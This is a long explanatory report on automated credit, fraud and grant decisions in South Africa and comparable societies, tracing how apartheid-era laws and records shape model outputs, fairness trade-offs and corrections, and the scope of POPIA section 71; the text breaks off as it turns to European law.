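# Automated decision systems in South Africa and other societies with a history of legal discrimination

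## What the discriminatory laws did and what records they left

For most of the twentieth century, South African law classified people by race and used the classification to decide where they could live, own land and work. The National Party, which took power in 1948, built these laws into the system known as apartheid. Parliament repealed the main statutes between 1986 and 1993. Lenders, insurers and government departments now use software to help decide who gets a loan, whose claim needs investigating and who qualifies for a grant. The software uses addresses, incomes, credit histories and property records, and much of this data was shaped by the repealed laws. The United States, India and Namibia face a related problem because of their own histories.

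### Automated decision systems

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or that produces a score or flag used to make one. Kaaniru and Orero, in *The Applications, Challenges and Regulation of Automated Decision-Making (ADM) in Africa*, also include both tools that replace the decision-maker and tools that only support a decision, and they treat machine learning as one subtype.

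A credit score is the most familiar case. The lender's software turns an applicant's recorded history into a number, and the lender approves or refuses the application according to a cut-off. Fuliza, a loan product of the Kenyan phone company Safaricom, lent 245 billion Kenyan shillings in 2020 based on automated credit profiles. Fraud-detection software flags a claim or payment as suspicious, and a person usually investigates. South Africa's First National Bank has a platform called Manila that flags possible fraud, money laundering and tax evasion. A database check is simpler. When someone applies for South Africa's Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant, a small monthly payment, computers compare the applicant's details with other records, and a match that suggests another income can end the application.

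Some of these systems follow fixed rules. An official writes down a condition, for example that anyone with recorded income above a threshold fails, and the computer applies it the same way every time. Others are learned models. Developers give an algorithm thousands of past cases with their outcomes, such as loans and whether the borrowers repaid, and the algorithm calculates how much weight each recorded fact should carry. A person's suburb can therefore affect the result even if nobody wrote a rule about it. Anyone with access can check a fixed rule line by line, and its faults generally lie in the rule itself or in the records. With a learned model, problems can also come from the past cases, which include the choices of past lenders.

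### The apartheid statutes

Decades before apartheid, the Natives Land Act of 1913, later renamed the Black Land Act, barred black Africans from owning or renting land outside reserves that covered about 7 percent of the country, according to the *Chronology of Apartheid Legislation* by the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era abuses. A 1936 Act enlarged the reserves to 13.6 percent and let officials clear "black spots", meaning black-owned land surrounded by white-owned land. The original text of the 1913 Act, reproduced in Politicsweb's *1913 Natives Land Act*, also restricted non-Africans from acquiring African-owned land, but Africans had far less land to choose from. Whites Writing Whiteness' *'Natives' Land Act, 1913* argues that the Act recognised a dispossession already under way in parts of the country.

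The other laws depended on the racial classifications made under the Population Registration Act of 1950. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Key Apartheid Legislation in South Africa*, the act required the state to register everyone from birth in one of four racial groups, and a Race Classification Board made the final decision in disputed cases. The International Commission of Jurists' *South Africa human rights and rule of law* (1988) puts the 1985 population at about 21.2 million Africans, 4.6 million whites, 2.9 million coloured people and 0.8 million Asians.

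Under the Group Areas Act, also of 1950, the government reserved areas for the exclusive use of one racial group, and people had to live in the area for the group they were classified in. Removals began in 1954 and affected almost exclusively black citizens, according to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *TRC Final Report*, which names Sophiatown, District Six, Cato Manor and South End among the communities destroyed. The commission's chronology attributes the Sophiatown removals to a separate resettlement law of 1954. Parliament re-enacted the Group Areas Act in 1957 and again in 1966. The chronology describes the 1966 version as not discriminatory in theory, though officials applied it to the advantage of whites. Software can also apply neutrally worded rules with unequal effects.

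Under a 1952 amendment to the pass laws, which controlled movement, every black African over sixteen had to carry a pass and needed permission to stay in an urban area for more than 72 hours. People who had lived in the area since birth were exempt from the 72-hour limit, as were those with ten years of continuous employment or fifteen of continuous residence there. A companion law, whose title referred to the abolition of passes, in fact replaced the provincial documents with a standard "reference book". The right of black Africans to live in a city therefore depended on a documented history of address and work.

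The homeland laws went further and were meant to strip black Africans of South African citizenship. A 1959 Act was intended to turn the reserves into separate ethnic states, and a 1970 Act assigned every black African to one of them. Transkei became nominally independent in 1976, Bophuthatswana in 1977, Venda in 1979 and Ciskei in 1981. According to the International Commission of Jurists, nearly six million people lived in those four states by the mid-1980s.

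| Law | In force from | Repealed |
|---|---|---|
| Natives Land Act | 1913 | 30 June 1991 |
| Population Registration Act | 1950 | 28 June 1991 |
| Group Areas Act (last version 1966) | 1950 | 30 June 1991 |
| Pass laws | 1945 and 1952 (main Acts) | 1 July 1986 |
| Homeland laws | 1959 and 1970 (main Acts) | By the interim Constitution of 1993 |

The racial terms remained in use after the register ended. In this report, "black" covers people classified as African, Coloured and Indian, and "black African" means the first group alone. "Coloured" is the official South African term for a group largely of mixed descent. Older documents are less consistent, and the Truth Commission's chronology uses "black" to mean only black Africans. The national census still asks for population group, mainly to support redress, although people now classify themselves. The Constitution allows measures to advance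 people disadvantaged by unfair discrimination, and employment equity and black economic empowerment laws set goals that can be checked only by counting people by group. An auditor needs the same categories to check whether a lender refuses black applicants more often than others.

### Records that outlasted the laws

The South African government removed race from its records in stages. From 1986, identity numbers no longer included a race code. The *Population Registration Act Repeal Act 114 of 1991* ended racial classification, though the existing register stayed in effect until the 1983 constitution ceased to apply. Records still contained proxies for race, which are facts such as an address or a surname that can suggest a person's race even when no file states it. An address is the obvious proxy, since much of the segregation that the Group Areas Act imposed persists today.

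Property records can also name the wrong owner. While the Group Areas Act was in force, some people bought homes in areas closed to them by registering the property in the name of somebody from the permitted group. The South African government's *Abolition of Racially Based Land Measures Act, 1991* (1991) legalized these arrangements retroactively and gave the parties six months to ask the deeds registrar to put the true owner's name on the title. Where nobody asked, the false entry presumably stayed. Many regulations made under the provisions the Act repealed also remained in force until a later authority withdrew them.

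An old record can carry discrimination into a new law, as the case of Mary Rahube shows. She had lived since 1977 in a family house in Mabopane, in what was then Bophuthatswana. Township regulations of 1962 allowed only the "head of a family" to hold formal rights in a house, and that meant a man. So in 1987 the family nominated her brother, who received a deed of grant the next year. In 1998 a reform statute, the Upgrading of Land Tenure Rights Act of 1991, took effect in the area and automatically converted such deeds into full ownership. The brother had moved out by then. In 2009 he went to court to evict Rahube.

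In *Rahube v Rahube and Others* (2018), the Constitutional Court of South Africa held the automatic conversion unconstitutional because it relied on a register from which women had been excluded. The case involved no computer, but its details matter for later arguments about software. Because no official made a decision, the court doubted that the constitutional right to fair administrative action applied. The statute did not provide for notice to the people living in the house. An appeal was possible only within a year of the entry in the register, and many occupants would not have known there was anything to appeal against. The court made its order retrospective to 27 April 1994 but left completed sales to good-faith buyers and finalised inheritances in place, reasoning that reopening them would create fresh injustice.

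### Land title, collateral and credit

The anthropologist Deborah James (2017), in *Undoing apartheid*, calls land and credit the "twin bases of apartheid". The two are connected because land can serve as collateral, the property a lender can take and sell if the borrower stops paying. A bank will lend a large sum over decades at a low rate to someone with collateral, while a borrower without it gets small, short-term loans at high rates, or nothing.

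*Financing Farm Purchases* describes how white buyers could borrow from banks, building societies or the state's Land Bank, which was created in 1912 and spread repayment over perhaps 20 or 30 years. The Land Bank did not lend to Africans. Some African buyers instead paid the seller directly, in instalments over two or three years. They avoided fees this way, but even those who paid reliably built no history with a bank.

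In the cities, most black Africans rented from the state. In 1978 Parliament introduced 99-year leases in the townships, the segregated residential areas on the urban edge, but black residents could not own homes there outright until 1986. Banks began to lend to employed black buyers as these restrictions eased. They pulled back in the early 1990s, after a recession, rising interest rates, badly built houses and politically organised repayment boycotts had left many loans unpaid. The banks were responding partly to real losses, but they reduced lending to whole areas, including to residents who had never missed a payment.

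Redlining, a term borrowed from the United States, means refusing to lend in an area regardless of who is applying. The news agency Inter Press Service reported that thousands of residents in 65 mostly black, low-income areas still faced redlining after the government set up a Mortgage Indemnity Fund in 1995 to bring lenders back. A resident of Meadowlands, in Soweto, said that people there learned of the redlining only while negotiating with the banks.

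The fullest official account of credit discrimination is the South African government's *Making Credit Markets Work* (2004), the policy paper behind the present credit law. It states that banks had historically refused to accept black people's assets as collateral, including former rental houses transferred to their occupants. Of about 2.3 million urban homes registered to black South Africans, only 5 to 10 percent carried a mortgage. Valuing these homes at an average of R50,000 each, the paper counted at least R115 billion of housing that could have secured loans but did not. People with a mortgage also found it easier and cheaper to get other kinds of credit, so the disadvantage extended to car loans and credit cards.

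The paper describes two separate credit markets. High-income consumers, about 15 percent of the population and predominantly white, had R261 billion of credit, while the low-income 67 percent had R21 billion. Per person, the richer group had more than fifty times as much. Borrowing costs also differed, ranging from about two points below the banks' prime rate on a mortgage to 30 percent a month on the shortest cash loans.

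It is harder to say how much of this was prejudice by lenders. The government blamed much of the split on its own outdated credit laws and on the slow registration and transfer of township houses, which made them hard to sell and so poor security. *Discrimination in Installment Lending By Retailers of Consumer Durables* (1996) comes closer to isolating the lenders' part. It looked at hire purchase, in which a shop sells furniture or appliances on instalments, and found black households 13 percent more likely to go without such a loan than households that matched them in everything except race. This is evidence that shops treated black customers unequally, but it leaves out whatever the laws had already done to incomes, jobs and property, because the study compared households that were alike in such things. The study proposed removing obvious clues to race from the application form, which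 works only if the rest of the form doesn't reveal race.

### What replaced the old system

The post-1994 constitutional order prohibits unfair discrimination, both direct and indirect, including neutral rules that disadvantage a protected group. The main change in credit law was the National Credit Act of 2005. According to the South African Reserve Bank's *The National Credit Act* (2006), the Act replaced the Usury Act of 1968 and the Credit Agreements Act of 1980 with one framework for every type of loan, and a new regulator and tribunal began work alongside it. The 2004 paper had also proposed a general ban on discrimination in granting credit and a right to ask why a lender had refused.

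It gave a mixed assessment of credit bureaux, the companies that collect repayment histories. Good records could leave less room for prejudice, and statistical analysis of them could even expose racial bias by a particular lender. But many black South Africans saw the bureaux and their "blacklists" as reinforcing discrimination. Both views have some merit. A bureau can only report what lenders send it, so people who save through stokvels (informal savings clubs) and borrow from relatives are likely to have a thin credit file, one with too little history for a reliable score.

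James (2022) notes in *Tackling reckless lending and indebtedness in South Africa* that most black South Africans were shut out of formal credit under apartheid, but that South Africans have borrowed extensively since the 1990s, much of it from unsecured lenders and loan sharks. This borrowing leaves a different kind of credit record. Someone who defaults on a loan at 30 percent a month might well have repaid one at a mortgage rate, but a lender cannot tell that from a file that shows only the default.

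### The comparison countries

A society counts as similar here if a law or an official practice once assigned rights by group. Namibia is the closest match to South Africa, which governed it as South West Africa until independence in 1990 and applied its own racial laws there. After independence, Namibia also kept South Africa's Usury Act and Credit Agreements Act, which South Africa later replaced.

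The United States counts as a society with a history of legal discrimination because of slavery, state segregation laws that lasted into the 1960s, and the federal housing agencies' part in redlining. Unlike South Africa, it never had a national race register or a single law assigning every resident to a zone, so the effects vary much more from city to city.

India fits this comparison least well because caste rules on work, residence and marriage rested mainly on custom, which neighbours, landlords and employers enforced without a statute. Colonial law added to these rules. The Criminal Tribes Acts, first passed in 1871, treated whole communities as criminal by birth and made their members register with the authorities, until India repealed the legislation in 1952. In Punjab, a 1900 law restricted sales of farmland to buyers outside listed "agricultural tribes". An Indian credit file that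 counts against a low-caste applicant may reflect one of these laws, but more often it probably reflects custom. Evidence from India is therefore more useful for understanding how inherited disadvantage enters data than for understanding the effects of discriminatory statutes.

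## Theory: how past discrimination enters a model that never sees race

A credit model learns from a table of old loans, with one row for each borrower. Most columns hold facts known on the day of the application, such as income, address and past repayments. One column, called the label, records whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. Even if no column records race, repealed laws can affect the model's output in five ways: through proxies for race, labels that record earlier biased decisions, missing records, real differences in repayment caused by poverty, and feedback from one refusal to the next. These often operate together, but a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

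### Proxies

Where segregation persists, data on where people live contains much of the same information as data on their race. If borrowers in a suburb once reserved for one group defaulted more often in the past, the algorithm lowers the score of everyone who lives there, including residents with steady jobs and clean records. According to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst called such duplicate information "redundant encodings". They also noted that many proxies are relevant to the decision. An address, for example, is correlated with race but also with house prices, which affect the value of collateral.

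Analysts often look for proxies by computing a variable's correlation with group membership across all applicants, but this can miss a proxy that is strong only within one range of the variable. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, tried this check on artificial data in which one group made up 20 percent of the population but 91 percent of the people within one such range. The correlation over the whole population was only 0.02, which a reviewer would probably dismiss as noise. A single former township among hundreds of postcodes could produce a similarly low correlation.

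Columns can also predict race in combination. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how well all the other columns together predict a protected attribute, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For race, the result was 0.98 in a data set on violent crime rates and 0.68 in one on employment. Because the result varies so much between data sets, a lender has to measure it in its own data.

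### Labels that record earlier decisions

A model can only learn to predict the outcome recorded in its training data. If the label is "approved by the loan officer", a model that fits it perfectly reproduces the officer's decisions and prejudices. Repayment is a better label, though it also depends on how expensive the loan was.

In a well-known case, American hospitals used an algorithm to choose patients for a programme of extra care. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) describes how the algorithm used patients' health spending to measure their need. Spending depends on access to care as well as on illness. The algorithm turned away Black patients at a higher rate than white patients, including people who needed the help.

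To measure the effect of false labels, Ceccon and colleagues changed a fifth of the disadvantaged group's good outcomes in the training data to bad, then tested the model on correct data. In a data set on income, the gap between men and women in the share of real good outcomes the model recognised rose from 8 to 21 percentage points. In the employment data, where proxies for race were weak, the gap stayed at 5 points, and changing all of the disadvantaged group's good outcomes to bad raised it only to 9. A model that cannot distinguish the groups spreads the damage over everyone, so biased labels widen the gap most where proxies are strong. Proxies are probably strong in South Africa, which spent forty years sorting people into racial zones.

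### Missing records

A thin credit file hurts a reliable borrower because it gives the lender little evidence of that reliability. A lender can tell a careful borrower from a careless one after ten years of repayments, but after two months both get roughly the score of a typical applicant, and the lender refuses both if the cut-off is higher. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) found that widely used US credit scores predict default less precisely for historically under-served groups. It traced this mainly to the credit reports themselves, including thin files, rather than to the absence of race from the scoring model. In the paper's model of the US mortgage market, making the scores equally precise for everyone would cut the gap in approval rates by about half.

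Missing outcomes are harder to notice than missing credit histories. A lender learns whether approved applicants repay, but never whether refused applicants would have. Researchers call this problem selective labels. Suppose two areas each have 1,000 applicants, and 90 percent of the applicants in each area would repay. In the first area 900 applicants have a credit file, in the second only 300, and those with a file are no more likely to repay than those without. The lender approves everyone with a file and nobody else.

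| | First area | Second area |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 900 | 900 |
| Approved (have a file) | 900 | 300 |
| Approved and repay | 810 | 270 |
| Refused (no file) | 100 | 700 |
| Refused but would have repaid | 90 | 630 |
| Default rate among borrowers | 10% | 10% |

The lender refuses 90 good payers in the first area and 630 in the second, and never learns that they would have repaid. Because 10 percent of borrowers default in each area, an auditor who compared default rates would conclude that the lender treats the areas alike. Approval rates reveal the difference, at 90 percent in the first area and 30 percent in the second, because they can be calculated without knowing who would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) also distinguishes measures that need outcomes from those that don't, and for those that do, it proposes predicting the missing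 outcomes with a second model. This works only to the extent that refused applicants resemble accepted ones.

A lender can lack repayment data for most of its applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) assembled 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. LendingClub rejected 337,277 of them, or 86 percent, and nobody knows how many of those people would have repaid. African digital lenders also have default figures only for the borrowers they selected, so *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) studies who has a bank account instead of who defaults.

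There is only weak evidence that adding more people from the neglected group to the training data narrows the gap between groups. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the disadvantaged group from the training data, the gap grew significantly in only two of eight tests. This is consistent with Blattner and Nelson's findings, because the people in Ceccon's test data had complete records, whereas a thin file lacks the data a prediction depends on. When a fifth of the group's good outcomes were false, in six of the eight tests the gap was smaller with the group left out than with it included, though often by less than the margin of error.

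### Poverty and base rates

Even when the records are complete and correct, groups can differ in their base rate, which is how often an outcome, here default, occurs in each group. A household with no savings and insecure work is more likely to miss payments after a funeral or a lost job than one that owns its house outright. Apartheid law kept black families from building up property, so a higher default rate among black borrowers can accurately reflect the law's effects. Part of the measured difference may come from the price of the loans, but the rest is real. A perfect model would reproduce it, and cleaning the data would not remove it, because the data contain no mistake.

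### Feedback

A refusal also affects the data used for later decisions. The 700 people the lender turned away in the second area still have no file at the end of the year, while the 300 borrowers have added twelve months of repayments to theirs. When the lender retrains its model, the new table again has three times as many borrowers from the first area as from the second.

Treating groups equally when deciding on loans may not stop past discrimination from affecting applicants. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) measures the smallest feasible change, for example in income or debt, that would get each refused applicant approved. A lender can have equal approval rates, or equal error rates, across groups and still require much larger changes from one group's refused applicants. A refusal delays someone who just missed the cut-off by some months, but it may be permanent for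 someone far below it.

### Why deleting race does not help

Leaving race out of the data, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, closes none of these routes. A person's suburb still indicates their race, and biased labels remain because they are in a different column. Removing race also doesn't add information to a thin file, make a poor household richer, or change the after-effects of a refusal.

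Deleting race from the data can make a model both less accurate and less fair. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, imagine a technology company that predicts job performance from the number of optional computer science courses a candidate took. Minority students took fewer because they felt alienated in those courses, so the number predicts almost nothing for them. A model that has access to group membership can disregard the number for those candidates, but a blind model applies the majority's pattern to everyone and rejects strong minority candidates. Pessach and Shmueli (2020) make the same point with an example in which disadvantaged candidates who score 1100 on a university entrance test do as well in the job as privileged candidates who score 1400. Both examples are invented, but a similar problem applies to credit, where the age of a person's oldest bank account means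 little if banks would not serve that person's neighbourhood.

*Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) provides some evidence to the contrary, finding that leaving out protected attributes outperformed explicit corrections. But its data were synthetic, and the paper suggests that real lending data may contain stronger proxies. This fits Ceccon's results, because a model without protected attributes has little means of discriminating when proxies are weak.

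### When fairness measures conflict

Different base rates limit what any model can achieve, even with perfect records. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, worked this out from a dispute about COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. In the data, 51 percent of black and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, and with base rates that far apart the two findings go together. The reason is an identity:

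FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

In lending, where "high risk" means a refusal, the symbols stand for the following:

- p is the base rate, the share of a group's applicants who would default.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of good payers whom the lender refuses, in other words the wrongful refusal rate.

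The identity follows from counting refusals. The lender correctly refuses a fraction p × (1−FNR) of all applicants. There are (1−PPV)/PPV wrongful refusals for each correct one, so multiplying the two gives the fraction of all applicants who are wrongly refused. Dividing that by the fraction who are good payers, 1−p, gives the FPR.

Suppose a lender screens two groups of 1,000 applicants, with default rates of 10 and 20 percent. In both groups, half of the applicants it refuses would have defaulted (a PPV of 0.5), and it fails to refuse 40 percent of those who would default (an FNR of 0.4). In the first group, the lender refuses 60 of the 100 defaulters and 60 of the 900 good payers, or 6.7 percent of the good payers. In the second, it refuses 120 of the 200 defaulters and 120 of the 800 good payers, or 15 percent. A good payer in the second group is therefore more than twice as likely to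 be refused, even though a refusal is equally reliable in both groups.

This lender would also pass the "80 percent rule", a common American test. Under the rule, which Pessach and Shmueli describe, each group's approval rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The lender approves 88 percent of the first group and 76 percent of the second, so the second group's rate is 86 percent of the first's.

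The identity proves that if base rates differ across groups and refusals are equally reliable, the two kinds of error cannot both be equal across groups unless the predictions are perfect. This applies to human loan officers as well as software. The identity does not explain why the base rates differ or show that they were measured correctly. Chouldechova warns that the COMPAS data miss offenders whom the police never identified, and that American police clear fewer than half of violent crimes. The identity also does not determine which measure should be allowed to differ across groups. An even-handed lender could produce a gap of 6.7 against 15 percent, but so could a prejudiced one.

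### Is an accurate prediction fair?

Suppose a lender's model is as accurate as a model can be, and it still refuses black applicants more often. One view is that this is fair. The lender did not pass the Land Act and cannot repair its effects one loan at a time. Two applicants who carry the same risk should get the same answer, and any other rule would decide between them by race. Lending to people who are likely to default also hurts them, because they end up with debt collectors and a worse credit record, as has often happened in South Africa since the 1990s. Northpointe defended COMPAS on similar grounds, arguing that a high-risk rating should mean the same thing whoever receives it.

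According to *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), creditworthiness is the only business aim that American courts have accepted as a justification for unequal lending outcomes. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 people who test, regulate or advise on lending models. One described a lender that compares a model's predictions with the historic default rates of black and white borrowers, and rates the model as low risk if it does not widen the gap between them.

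Critics answer that this treats history as neutral, because accuracy is measured against outcomes that the injustice helped to produce. A bank may refuse people a loan because they have no house to offer as security, when they have no house because the state barred their grandparents from owning one. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that race is a relation created by institutions, and that treating it as a fixed personal attribute hides the institutions' role. The model also harms people who have done nothing to deserve it. In the example above, the lender refuses 120 people in the second group who would have repaid. Good payers in that group are refused at a higher rate than those in the first because more people in their group are poor. These refusals then help to keep the group poor, which helps to make the same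 prediction accurate again the next year.

Ho and Xiang describe the legal version of this disagreement as one between anticlassification, the principle that the law should not sort people by race, and antisubordination, the principle that it should protect the disadvantaged. They propose that American government bodies base the size of a correction on how much of today's gap the institution itself caused. Applied to lenders, this would require a larger correction from a bank that redlined townships than from one founded last year.

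More data cannot resolve the dispute, because both sides can accept every figure. But the accuracy defence applies only where the prediction is accurate, which means only to differences that come from poverty. It does not justify the lender in the two-area example, whose refusals in the second area are wrong nine times out of ten, or a model trained on the choices of prejudiced loan officers. Anyone relying on the defence must first show how much of a gap is real risk and how much is bad data, and lenders seldom have the records to do so.

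### Technical corrections

The most direct correction is to set a separate cut-off for each group. In the base-rate example, the lender could relax the cut-off for the second group until it wrongly refused only 6.7 percent of good payers there too. If PPV stayed at 0.5, FNR would have to rise to 73 percent, and the lender would refuse 53 of the 200 defaulters instead of 120. In practice it would probably refuse more than 53, because when a lender refuses only the riskiest applicants, a larger share of them would have defaulted. Another drawback is that two people with the same score can get different decisions because of their race. Ho and Xiang conclude that this would violate the US ban on race-based credit decisions.

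Constrained training makes the adjustment while the model is being built. Normally the algorithm minimises prediction errors. Pessach and Shmueli explain that developers can add a penalty that grows with the gap between groups, and set how much accuracy they will give up to shrink that gap. The finished model need not use an applicant's race, but it may then have a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness than a model that uses race openly. Sharma, who works at the US lending company Upstart, adjusts a single column suspected of revealing race instead of the whole model. In a test that predicted income from Californian census data, deleting the education column lowered the accuracy score from 0.896 to 0.887. Several adjusted versions of the column revealed less about race than the original and avoided between 51 and 89 percent of that loss.

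Most recent work concerns a third correction, the search for a less discriminatory model. Training involves random choices, so the same data can yield many models that are about equally accurate but refuse different people. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trained about four million models on public data sets, including one on mortgages. Within a given data set and method, the gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 percent between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 percent. After about 60 models, each new one improved the result by only hundredths of a percent. Computing power for the whole experiment would have cost about $165, but the training samples were small. A real lender's data sets are much larger, so its models would probably differ less and cost more to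 train.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, asked whether accuracy and equal approval rates must conflict. They score a model by the share of good payers it approves minus a weighted share of the defaulters it approves. With equal weights, the lender in the base-rate example scores 0.49. Their formula implies that for any lender scoring up to 0.94, there is a rule with equal approval rates and at least the same score. Equal approval rates therefore require a lower score only for models far more accurate than this one. However, such a rule might depend on information that no credit file contains. They also proved that finding the best alternative is computationally intractable in general, though a lender with full information could get close to it efficiently.

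Lenders' searches are more modest. Most of the people Black and colleagues interviewed about the search described removing one column at a time and retraining the model, which changes little if other columns contain the same information. A few lenders build thousands of candidate models and pick the fairest within 1 or 2 percent of the best performance. Some modellers refuse to accept any loss of performance, and one interviewee had heard them object to a difference of 0.000001 in the accuracy score. Yet the same companies may let a model's performance fall by several percent before they retrain it.

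Choosing one of several equally accurate models may also be unfair to individuals, because another model might have approved someone the chosen model refuses. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) reports a proposal to pick the model at random for this reason. But *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that a random pick may be much more discriminatory than the least discriminatory model available. If the choice is otherwise arbitrary, there is a good case for choosing the model with the smallest gap between groups.

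All these corrections need race data. Separate cut-offs require the race of each applicant, while constrained training and the search require it for past cases, because they must measure the gap they are meant to shrink. Some lenders infer race from surnames and addresses, but *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a model can be fair to the inferred groups and unfair to the real ones. Recorded categories have problems too. Hanna and colleagues found that even ProPublica's reporters did not know how the county behind the COMPAS data had decided each defendant's race. Many American lenders also keep race data from the people who build the models, for fear of breaking the law. One engineer told Black and colleagues that modellers would be told only that they had to change a model, and would not see the analysis that showed what was wrong with it.

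Better models cannot make up for outcomes that nobody observed. In the two-area example, a lender could train thousands of models on its borrowers and choose the fairest, but it would still have no repayment data on people without a file. It could collect that data by lending to some of them. If it lent to 100 of the 700 refused applicants in the second area, chosen at random, about 90 would repay and 10 would default. The lender would have to accept the losses on those 10 loans to identify the 90 good payers.

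## What the law gives a person facing an automated decision

Section 71 of South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) is the Act's one provision written for software that makes decisions about people, and almost every phrase in it narrows the group who can use it. People outside that group still have rights under credit and equality law, which apply whether a person or a computer made the decision.

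### When section 71 applies

Under the *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (2013), as published in the Government Gazette, a person "may not be subject to" a decision that has legal consequences for them, or affects them "to a substantial degree", if it is based solely on automated processing. The protection applies only if the processing is meant to profile the person, for example by their creditworthiness, reliability, location, health or conduct. Companies have the same protection.

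POPIA does not define "a substantial degree", and Novazi (2025), in *Automated Decision-Making and the Right to an Explanation Under POPIA*, found no South African case that interprets the phrase. European regulators, whose law uses similar wording, treat the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a significant effect. Novazi proposes that South African courts do the same for decisions about credit, jobs and social benefits. It is also unclear whose view of the effect counts, since an extra R250 a month on a loan can be a nuisance to one household and a large part of another's food budget.

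The profile requirement could exclude some of the simplest systems. A credit score is plainly a profile. But some systems only compare a grant applicant's identity number with a payroll file and end the application if they find an income. A government department could argue that checking this one fact does not create a profile. The state can also be exempt when it looks for fraud. According to Leipsig's *Regulating Automated Decision-Making*, POPIA does not apply to a public body's work to prevent or detect unlawful activity, to the extent that other legislation provides adequate safeguards.

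Most of the argument about section 71 is over the word "solely". *Vetting and Screening Data Subjects Under POPIA*, a newsletter from the legal publisher Juta, takes it to mean no human involvement. On that reading, an organisation can avoid section 71 by having someone click "confirm". Under the stricter European guidelines, the human must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and must actually consider it. Novazi favours this approach and reports research suggesting that even real reviewers often lack the time, expertise or incentive to challenge a computer's recommendation.

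Lawyers also disagree about whether section 71 is a prohibition or a right to object. A prohibition would require an organisation to fit within an exception before it starts, whereas a right to object would let software go on deciding until somebody complains, and people who don't know that software decided will not complain. Novazi prefers the prohibition but thinks the wording supports both readings, quoting the phrase "shall have the right not to be subject to". That phrase is close to the European wording. The prohibition is the better reading because the gazetted wording is "may not be subject to", which is the language of a ban, and the law firm Werksmans reads it as one. POPIA's general list of rights describes protection from such decisions as a right, but it refers back to section 71 for the content.

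### The exceptions and the safeguards

The contract exception covers decisions an organisation takes in connection with concluding or carrying out a contract, provided it has met the person's request or taken "appropriate measures" to protect their interests. A separate exception covers decisions governed by a law or an industry code of conduct that specifies protective measures. Consent is not an exception, although Novazi lists it as one, so a lender cannot avoid section 71 by having applicants tick a consent box on the application form.

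Under the contract exception, appropriate measures must include an opportunity for the person to make representations about the decision. The organisation must also give the person "sufficient information about the underlying logic" of the processing to make those representations. The section sets no deadline and does not require a human to read the representations or anyone to reconsider the decision. The definition of appropriate measures refers only to the contract exception, so an industry code could offer something different.

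Section 71 also doesn't require anyone to tell applicants that software made the decision. Novazi derives this duty from POPIA's general rules on notification. Those rules cover what an organisation must disclose when it collects information, such as its purpose and the likely recipients, but they don't mention automated decisions. A court might extend them, but for now an applicant may have a right to respond to a decision without knowing it.

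### Three loan applications

Suppose Lerato uses a bank's app to apply for R50,000 over three years, and the software refuses her within seconds. Nobody at the bank saw the application, the software's score is a profile of her creditworthiness, and a refusal of credit very probably affects her to a substantial degree. *Artificial Intelligence has POPIA implications*, a guide by the law firm Webber Wentzel, also uses a bank loan to explain section 71. The bank will rely on the contract exception. Lerato could reply that there was no contract, but the exception's words "in connection with" are probably wide enough to cover a decision not to conclude one. Because the bank did not meet her request, it must let her make representations and give her the information she needs to make them. If it does neither, and no industry code governs the decision, the refusal breaches section 71.

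Faizel applies for the same loan and gets it, but at 24 percent a year when most of the bank's customers pay 14. He will pay about R9,100 more over the three years. Whether the bank owes him a hearing or information depends on how his request is defined. If he asked for R50,000 over three years, the bank met his request and owes him neither, but if he asked for a loan at the usual price, the exception doesn't apply. POPIA took this exception from the European Union's 1995 data protection directive, which Leipsig describes as the benchmark that POPIA followed. The idea was presumably that people who get what they asked for have nothing to contest. That reasoning works for yes-or-no decisions but works badly when software sets a price.

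Read literally, section 71 favours the bank, because applicants usually fill in an amount and a term and leave the rate to the lender. Faizel's best answer is that a loan contract always has a price and he never requested this one. But he would first have to discover that other people pay less. This may be the most serious gap in section 71 for people whose records carry the effects of apartheid, because lenders that price by risk can charge them more instead of refusing them.

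Bongani applies in a branch. A clerk types in his details, sees a low score on the screen, and refuses him. If the clerk has no power to override the score, the clerk's only contribution is typing, and section 71 should apply. If clerks often depart from the score after looking at payslips or asking questions, the decision is not solely automated. The case is harder to judge if the clerk is formally allowed to override the score but has never done so. The bank's logs would largely settle the question, because they can show how often clerks disagree with the software and how long they spend on each file, but Bongani does not have them. On Juta's reading, he would lose even if he did.

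### European and British law

The EU's counterpart is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 directive. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have made Article 22 stronger than its wording suggests.

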